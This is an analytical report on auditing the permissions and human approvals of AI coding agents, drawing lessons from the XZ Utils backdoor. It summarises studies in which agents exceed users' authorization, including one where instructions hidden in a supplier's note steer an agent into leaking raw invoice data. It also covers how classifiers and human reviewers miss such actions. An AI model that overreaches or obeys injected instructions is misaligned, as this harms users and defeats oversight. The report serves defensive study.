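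Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers who approve actions carelessly may also experience more incidents. Either way, training people about past incidents seems unlikely to make them review actions more closely.

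Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't establish why, though having something concrete to look at may help.

### Measuring reviewers with planted requests

A company can test its own reviewers by copying the main idea of the experiment. Occasionally, the software shows a clearly dangerous request that the agent never made, such as one to upload the customer list to a public website. Approving or rejecting it only records the answer. The reviewer then learns that it was a test, so that nobody starts investigating a leak, and sees the real request.

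The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, as one way to make sure their input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI companies' agents and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers who back them up. It says nobody has run or published a comparable test of those reviewers. It also estimates that Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent sessions a week, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity.

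A planted request has to be one that any competent reviewer would refuse. If it is debatable, a "miss" may just be a difference of opinion. Several people who labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately about which were risky, with an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. If managers use the results to rank people, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, so the company should also count how many legitimate requests they reject.

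The number of tests depends on what the company wants to learn. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² planted requests. For a rate near 13.6 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs 181. If one request in 50 is planted and a developer sees 20 requests a day, the test would take 9,050 requests, or nearly two years of that developer's work. Planting requests more often would shorten the test but also make the developer more alert than usual.

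Most companies don't need such a precise figure. Ten planted requests, which would take 25 working days at the same pace, can tell a good reviewer from a very bad one. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, someone who catches 90 percent of dangerous requests passes about 99 times in 100, while someone who catches 13.6 percent passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten requests can't tell a reviewer who catches 80 percent from one who catches 90, but companies rarely need to know that urgently.

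### Requests that are harmless one at a time

Even a reviewer who catches every dangerous request can miss privilege accumulation, because none of the invented company's eight grants looked dangerous on its own.

The same thing can happen within one task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so only someone who remembers the restriction and knows where the file came from can see the problem.

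The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
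| The same facts, with a sentence linking the earlier steps to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The linking sentence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the range of plausible effects included zero. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

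These volunteers could see the whole history of a short task, whereas the company's grants came months apart from five approvers. A request for a new permission could still show what the agent can already do and which forbidden combination the permission would complete. In June the release manager would have read that the agent could already merge updates and edit the tests, and that with publishing rights it could ship a change to customers alone. She might have approved the request anyway, perhaps with an end date, but she would have known what she was approving. The software should write this summary from the list made in step one, not from the agent's description of itself.

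The auditor can test this kind of review too, by planting a request for a permission that is harmless alone but forbidden in combination with those the agent already has. If the approver misses the problem and had no way to see the other permissions, the failure is in the design of the approval prompt.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking someone to approve a routine command uses up attention they may need later for a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* therefore treats oversight partly as a problem of allocating limited attention. One way to conserve that attention is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished pull request. The second approval matters because the agent may not have done what it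 planned. The 39 percent rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do engage with decisions of this size.

*Aegis OS* (2026) tests a system that lets an agent work in a separate copy of the files and asks for approval once, before the changes take effect. Over 50 test tasks, this cut the number of prompts from 860 to 50, and the estimated time people spent answering them from 72 minutes to about 4. Both estimates work out to five seconds per prompt, so they assume that someone can judge the result of a whole task as quickly as a single change. If each final review took five minutes, the 50 reviews would take over four hours, which might be worthwhile but is longer than the 72 minutes estimated for the original 860 prompts.

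Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their blocking rate for the seven actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

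The rules themselves let through few of the overreaching actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the people without rules. Having set some rules, they may have felt that they had already made the important decisions.

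### A second approver

Half the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they require additional human review for high-risk changes. How much this helps depends on how many dangerous requests each reviewer catches. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6 percent, and whose mistakes are unrelated, together catch about 25 percent. Ten such reviewers would together still miss about 23 percent. If each caught only 5 percent, as the testers did late in a session, the ten would miss about 60 percent.

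Reviewers' mistakes are also likely to be correlated, because they see the same prompt, often under the same deadline, and each may assume the other has read it. The experiment with testers hints at this. Testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Adding a tester's judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

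A second approver adds more when they check something different from the first. At the invented company, the developer could check what a command does while the team lead checks the agent's full list of permissions. Testing the first reviewer before adding another also makes sense, because one person who catches 80 percent of dangerous requests does slightly better than ten who each catch 13.6 percent, even if the ten make unrelated mistakes.

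### Automatic classifiers

Boredom can make human reviewers less careful, but it doesn't affect a classifier, and the testers' results strongly support using one against blatantly dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. Users had chosen their own approval mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

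Less obvious cases are harder to catch. Anthropic reported in its earlier account that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

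*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures from an outside test of three coding agents, which were given maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files. Of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, Claude Code's automatic approval let through 13 of 24 (54 percent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 percent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 percent).

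These results are consistent with the 89 percent figure because the testers' commands were plainly dangerous, while most of these were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, so a reviewer would have had to know it already. A colleague might have known whose files they were, but the study didn't test people.

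When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, the approval systems let through 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in place, none attempted a forbidden action. Swapping in stronger models brought no consistent improvement, so a sentence such as "merge only updates to libraries we already use" may help the company more than a stronger classifier. But the researchers took their rules from the answer key, so those rules were more complete than a busy team lead would write.

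Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is reasonable advice if they examine each change rather than click through it as one of fifty approvals.

### Models that predict the user's answer

Another remedy is to train a model on a person's past decisions and let it answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share with various tools. Their model predicted the answers from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 94.4 percent of the time when it was highly confident, but it was highly confident on only about a quarter of the requests. Across all requests, it was right 85.1 percent of the time and would have granted 15.2 percent of those that people had refused.

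"Right" here means that the model gave the same answer as the person, whether or not that answer was sensible. The participants granted unnecessary access much more often than they withheld necessary access, and only 18.7 percent of them made appropriate choices for at least 90 percent of the data types they saw. A model that perfectly predicts the choices of someone who shares too much will also share too much. The study also covered personal data in imagined scenarios, and predicting who may see a travel itinerary is quite different from predicting who may publish software.

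A model that learns from approvals can make a bad habit permanent. Suppose the developer at the invented company approves forty requests to edit the build settings on busy afternoons without reading them. The model learns that the developer tends to approve such requests and starts approving them automatically. The developer then stops seeing them, so the model has no refusals to learn from. If the model also answers renewal requests, it will keep extending permissions that were given expiry dates so that someone would reconsider them.

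The study's model also tended to follow recommendations based on similar users, even when those recommendations were wrong. In a company where everyone clicks through the same prompts, similar users would do little to correct one another's mistakes.

Refusals are probably safer to learn from than approvals, since a refusal takes some effort and a wrong one usually causes only a delay. The company could let a model decline requests that resemble ones the developer has turned down, and use the model's predictions to choose which requests to examine more closely. A person should still decide whether to grant a new standing permission or one that would complete a forbidden combination, and the auditor should still test that person with planted requests.

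## Which of these audits would have caught the XZ case

Three of the four permission audits would have flagged XZ Utils before Jia Tan added the malicious files on 23 February 2024, and the earliest flag would have come 20 months before that date. This test favors the audits, because anyone who applies them today already knows about the backdoor. The table gives the first date on which the public record would have justified a flag.

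| Audit | Earliest flag | Time before the malicious files | What the auditor would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of approvals (step four) | 8 June 2022 | 20 months | One tired approver under pressure from strangers |
| List of powers (step one) | 12 December 2022 | 14 months | A contact form that gave only Jia Tan's address |
| Powers in combination (step two) | 20 March 2023 | 11 months | One person who could commit, sign versions and receive reports of faults |
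| Unused permissions (step three) | None | None | Powers in regular use |

### How early each flag would have come

On 8 June 2022, Collin told the mailing list that his ability to look after the project had been limited. He was the only person who could grant permissions, and a stranger was demanding a new maintainer. An auditor could have concluded that Collin was badly placed to vet a new maintainer without knowing who Kumar and Ens were. But Jia Tan had no permissions yet, so the finding would have been about Collin. The natural response would have been to get him some help, and Jia Tan was the person available to provide it.

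The list of powers would have looked unremarkable until December. Collin had just set up an address that forwarded bug reports to himself and Jia Tan, and twelve days later Jia Tan's form on GitHub left Collin out. Anyone comparing the two entries would probably have assumed this was an oversight and asked Jia Tan to correct it.

How early the combination audit would have flagged Jia Tan depends on which rule the auditor had written down. A rule against merging one's own changes without review would have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, the date *Beneath the Mask* gives for the first such merge. By 20 March 2023, Jia Tan could also sign versions and was taking over as the contact for Google's fuzzing service. By 4 May, still more than nine months before the malicious files appeared, Jia Tan was also building the release archives.

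For a few months before that, the project had a rough, seemingly unplanned separation of duties. Jia Tan could commit, but Collin still built the archives. An auditor in April 2023 could have asked Collin to keep building them.

The check for unused permissions would not have flagged Jia Tan's commit access, because Jia Tan committed often. A 30-day count would sometimes have shown the release permission as unused, since releases were months apart, but the same would be true for the release manager of almost any small project. An expiry date would at least have made Collin decide whether to renew the permission. He probably would have, though he might have hesitated after version 5.4.5, when Jia Tan wouldn't admit to an obvious packaging mistake.

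Google also approved a request on weak evidence in July 2023, when Jia Tan asked to change how its fuzzing service tested XZ Utils. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, a program labeled the request "ready to merge" because the sender was a listed contact with a history of contributions to the project, and Google's team quickly accepted it. Jia Tan had become a listed contact only that March, so the program was already using one grant as evidence for the next decision.

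### What a flag would have meant

The combination audit would have flagged Collin long before it flagged Jia Tan. Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, according to Przymus and Durieux, and for most of that time he could write the code, publish it and handle the complaints by himself. A careful auditor in early 2022 would have recommended a second maintainer, and by the end of the year Jia Tan had become one.

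In a two-person volunteer project, each person can normally do nearly everything, because otherwise work would stop whenever one of them was ill or on holiday. A flag in March 2023 would therefore have pointed to an arrangement that Collin already knew about and had chosen for good reasons.

Nobody had the job of raising it, either. Distributors looked at packages, GitHub hosted the code, and Google confirmed one change of contact with Collin. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's entry on the case, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, mentions a "lack of visibility into maintainer activities". A participant at the government meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* said that no one is really reviewing open-source code.

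### Looking for suspicious contributors

Another audit could look for people who behave like Jia Tan. For *Beneath the Mask*, the researcher Ruby Nealon collected public data on XZ Utils and 19 other projects that systemd uses directly or indirectly. Of 1,996 people who had written pull requests, 40 (2 percent) had merged at least one of their own without anyone else reviewing it. Most of the 1,996 presumably had no permission to merge anything, so the share must be much higher among those who did.

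Nineteen of the 40 had first merged their own work within two years of their first commit. Nealon removed those who had started more than four years ago and a few with inconsistent dates, which left four names, including Jia Tan.

The other three were innocent. One of them looked the most suspicious of anyone in the data on two measures, having merged 43 of their own pull requests, compared with Jia Tan's 24, and started after two months, compared with Jia Tan's ten. This person had become the main maintainer after meeting the previous one face to face. Another was a long-standing contributor whose older work was under a different email address, and the third used a work address at a large technology company.

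Nealon concludes that the search is suitable for finding possible cases of social engineering. It takes little effort to run, and four names are few enough to look into. But Nealon designed it around published accounts of Jia Tan, so its success in finding Jia Tan is weak evidence that it would find the next attacker.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) combined more kinds of evidence: the size and timing of commits, each author's influence across the project's files, and the mood and style of written messages. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin, and the largest changes came around the time of the backdoor. Jia Tan's influence on the code also rose over time, with peaks around the malicious changes.

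Most of these signals are hard to interpret. The sizes of Jia Tan's changes varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 492 lines, so the average is a poor guide to a typical change. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that some harmless commits also came at odd hours. They sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by writing style and found that two groups fitted best, which might mean two writers, or one writer who sounds different when thanking a contributor and when arguing about a bug.

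Their paper sets out a research plan and shows that researchers can line up social and technical data on the same timeline. It can't show how many honest contributors would look just as strange, because it studies only one project, whose attacker was already known. An alarm based on the largest changes would also have come in early 2024, long after the combination audit's alarm.

Participants at the industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* thought that a contributor's whole history reveals more about intent than a single commit. That seems right in general, but Jia Tan's history up to January 2024 would have wrongly suggested good intent.

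### Five hundred false alarms for one attacker

Suppose 10,000 contributors have powers like Jia Tan's and one of them is malicious. Suppose also an audit that always catches the attacker and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others. These figures are all invented, but they favor the audit.

The audit flags the attacker and about 500 honest people (5 percent of 9,999), so each flagged person has a 1 in 501 chance, or about 0.2 percent, of being malicious. If each investigation takes a day, checking all of them takes more than two working years, and an investigator who has cleared 200 people in a row will probably not check the next one very carefully.

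A lower error rate helps only to a limited extent. Nealon's search wrongly flagged 3 of 1,995 people, or 0.15 percent. At that rate, it would still flag 15 innocent people for each attacker, and a search tuned to one known case would probably do worse on new data.

Suspicion mainly harms volunteers. Przymus and Durieux point out that a maintainer who examines helpful contributions too harshly may drive away people the project needs. Losing even one contributor would have been hard for Collin in 2022.

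The arithmetic matters much less if a flag leads to a check on the flagged person's power. Suppose all 501 flagged people can publish a release alone. That finding is true of all of them, honest or not. Each project can then require a second person to build the archive independently and compare the two archives before publication. This accuses nobody, and it constrains the attacker even if nobody identifies them.

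Involving a second person takes extra work, and some projects don't have one. A distributor or a company that depends on the software could lend somebody for an hour at each release, which seems more realistic than investigating every maintainer.

### Checking the release

Checks on the finished product happen much later than permission audits. They could not have detected the bad archives before 24 February 2024, when Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, but that was still nearly five weeks before Freund's public report. A release check can also identify a particular file, whereas a permission audit only shows what someone could do.

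The most obvious check is to compare the release archive with the repository. One packager wrote on a Debian mailing list (2024) that they did this routinely and had assumed other packagers had tools for it, but apparently not all of them had. The packager thought an automatic check might have spared Debian the problem.

Kekäläinen (2025), another Debian developer, concludes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that a careful packager would not have caught the backdoor this way. Legitimate archives also differ from the repository, often by a great deal. The archive for version 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, includes a generated file of 26,434 lines that the repository lacks, and has dozens of smaller differences. A simple comparison would have flagged 5.6.0 on its first day, but it would also flag 5.8.1, and packagers soon learn to ignore a warning they see at every release.

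A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Reproducible builds reveal tampering between the source and the finished program. But if the source archive is already compromised, people who build from it separately will get the same compromised program, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* notes.

Malka (2025), a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposes a way around both problems in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. He suggests building the program twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Harmless differences such as extra manual pages shouldn't affect the compiled library, so the comparison wouldn't flag them.

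Malka tried this on the backdoored version 5.6.1. At first the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor targeted other distributions and did nothing on NixOS. When he made the build resemble one of the targets, the libraries differed, and the one from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. On Debian, which was a target, the same comparison should have shown a difference as soon as someone built 5.6.0 there, around 26 February.

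The method works only for programs that build reproducibly. XZ Utils built reproducibly in all 17 snapshots of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023, but in 12 of those snapshots, one or two of the other basic packages did not.

Least privilege can also apply to the build itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a tool called Foreman that gives each stage of a build access only to certain files. The researchers wrote a short rule barring the compile stage of XZ Utils from opening the test data folder, which it ordinarily has no reason to read. When they built the compromised version, Foreman warned about exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule makes sense for many projects and could be written without knowing about the backdoor, although the researchers did know about it when they chose the example.

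Language models can compare compiled programs too. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 summarized the differences between the compiled 5.6.0 library and a clean one, and correctly classified them as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified the change as harmless when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when it used GPT-5's. Today's models are considerably stronger. However, the XZ backdoor was famous by 2025, so a model may have partly recognized it, and a test on one malicious release doesn't measure how often a model would raise false alarms on harmless ones.

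*Not In My Git Yard* did measure false alarms. Its tool, Lily, feeds a new version varied inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of requests each run makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm only if the pattern is unusual for the new version and the old version doesn't produce it from the same input. In repeated trials on 13 projects, Lily detected an average of 90 percent of backdoored commits and 83 percent of backdoored releases. It wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of safe commits and 4.3 percent of safe releases. The paper lists three past incidents that Lily would probably have stopped, but XZ Utils isn't one of them.

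A rate of 4.3 percent means 430 false alarms in 10,000 safe releases, almost as many as in the hypothetical audit of people. But each of Lily's alarms comes with the suspicious lines, fewer than a dozen even for very large updates. If a maintainer can judge each alarm in ten minutes, all 430 take about 72 hours. Clearing a person who was wrongly flagged takes longer and may leave them resentful.

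### The 2024 assessment of defenses

Mario Lins and colleagues wrote *On the critical path to implant backdoors* within weeks of the discovery. They divided the attack into five stages, from building trust to using the backdoor, and considered which known defenses might have interrupted it.

At the first stage, Lins and colleagues discuss proof of identity for new maintainers. Debian's package maintainers already do something similar by confirming one another's identity in person. A verified name might have deterred whoever ran the Jia Tan account. But Lins and colleagues warn that people can steal an identity or pay someone to lend theirs, and that publishing real names could endanger maintainers of privacy software in some countries.

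Compulsory review would have required someone else to check Jia Tan's changes before they were merged into the official code. In XZ Utils the reviewer would have been Collin, who let a flawed security change through in the same week as the first bad release. Better funding might have given him more time to review changes. The paper also suggests that paid maintainers would be less inclined to hand critical tasks to people they can't fully trust.

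Another proposal is a transparency log, a public record of every release, which lets key owners spot releases that someone else published with their stolen key. By itself, the log would have done little against Jia Tan, whose releases were authorized and appeared under the expected name. It becomes more useful if each entry also identifies the exact source code, because anyone can then rebuild the release and compare the result with the published version.

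The recommendation that most directly addresses the weakness is to stop making archives on developers' own machines. The project's hosting platform can build them automatically instead, from instructions stored in the repository where others can read them. Sandboxing, which tightly restricts what a library can access, would have limited the damage, but it takes a lot of work to set up for each program.

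Lins and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and speculative. It is useful for matching defenses to stages of the attack, but they ran no experiments, so it can't show how often any of these measures would succeed. They also expect other routes of attack to remain open even if projects adopt every measure.

### What projects and distributors changed

XZ Utils recovered quickly. Collin published clean releases and the first full version of his review notes on 29 May 2024, and moved the project's website back to the domain he controls. A long-standing contributor, also active in the Gentoo distribution, became the second maintainer, according to Przymus and Durieux. In August 2026, Collin's page at Tukaani still listed his article on the lessons of the incident as unfinished and didn't mention any rule that two people must take part in a release. Collin signed the archive for 5.8.1 himself,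 so the project might well fail a combination audit today, much as it would have in 2021.

Within days, some distributors changed where they got the code. Arch Linux began building XZ Utils from the repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku switched to repository snapshots two days later, according to Cox. Malka opened a request to add his double build to NixOS as a safeguard, but it was still a proposal in March 2025. The PostgreSQL database project makes its release archives reproducible, so anyone can check that they were generated from the repository without tampering.

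Debian's developers disagreed about how much such a switch would achieve. In Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argues that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put everything there. The reply concedes that the benefit is uncertain, but suggests that somebody might have noticed because more developers build and test from the repository. Both points are reasonable, since building from the repository doesn't remove malicious code but does give reviewers and users the same code.

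Debian has since gone furthest on reproducible builds. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now keeps new packages out of the testing branch if they cannot be reproduced, and blocks existing packages that become less reproducible. heise online's *Debian 14* reports that the rule applies to the next major version.

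This is an improvement, but it compares the finished package with the source archive that Debian used, so version 5.6.0 would probably have passed. As of October 2025, Kekäläinen knew of no Debian system that checked whether source archives really came from the original project. About 93 percent of Debian's source packages had a repository on its own server, but nothing forced those repositories to match what packagers uploaded.

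One of the most effective changes applied least privilege to software and didn't require anyone to suspect Jia Tan. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March, before anyone had found the backdoor. Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack once distributors adopted it, because the login program would no longer have loaded the compromised library.

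### Running the same audits on an agent

A company can look up an agent's permissions in its own services, whereas outside researchers studying XZ Utils had to infer Jia Tan's commit access from its first visible use. The company can also repeat the combination test at each new grant and act on the result the same day.

Tests of approvals probably gain the most, because the invented company can plant a dangerous request and see whether its release manager refuses it. Nobody could decently have tested Collin this way in June 2022, and he had no employer who could have lightened his workload if he failed.

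False alarms may also be less of a problem with agents, because an agent can cause harm through an ordinary mistake, without a rare attacker. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents with a dangerous combination of permissions would cause serious harm within a year. An audit that catches all of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest produces 495 false alarms, so about one flag in six is right. A flag would still be a poor basis for judging a particular agent, but it would justify involving a second party in that agent's releases.

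The company has far better logs than Collin did, but they improve use counts less than one might expect. An agent that publishes every week still passes the audit, as Jia Tan would have.

The company can also build its releases automatically from the repository, so the agent never makes an archive by hand. This closes the gap Jia Tan used, as long as the agent can't change the build instructions. In the invented company, the agent has been able to edit the build settings since April, so someone would have to withdraw that permission first.

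Even then, comparing the repository, archive and finished program would not catch the agent's most likely failure, which is merging a bad update. The update would be in the official code, so the archive would match, the build would be reproducible, and customers would still receive the bad update. To catch it, the company needs a person to read the change or a test of how the new version behaves.

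Maintainers who receive work from outside agents have none of these advantages. For them, Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, as many projects already do with Dependabot, a program that proposes updates. A person who sends a hundred machine-written fixes would then not build the kind of reputation that earned Jia Tan commit access. Like a ban on agents, this works only if maintainers know a machine did the work.

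A company that owns the agent also has to decide who receives the flag. In the invented company, five people approved the eight grants, and each of them would lose something if the agent lost a permission. If the flag goes to the release manager on the day before her leave, she has much the same reason to dismiss it that Collin had. It should go to someone who can withdraw the permission and whose work doesn't depend on the agent that week.
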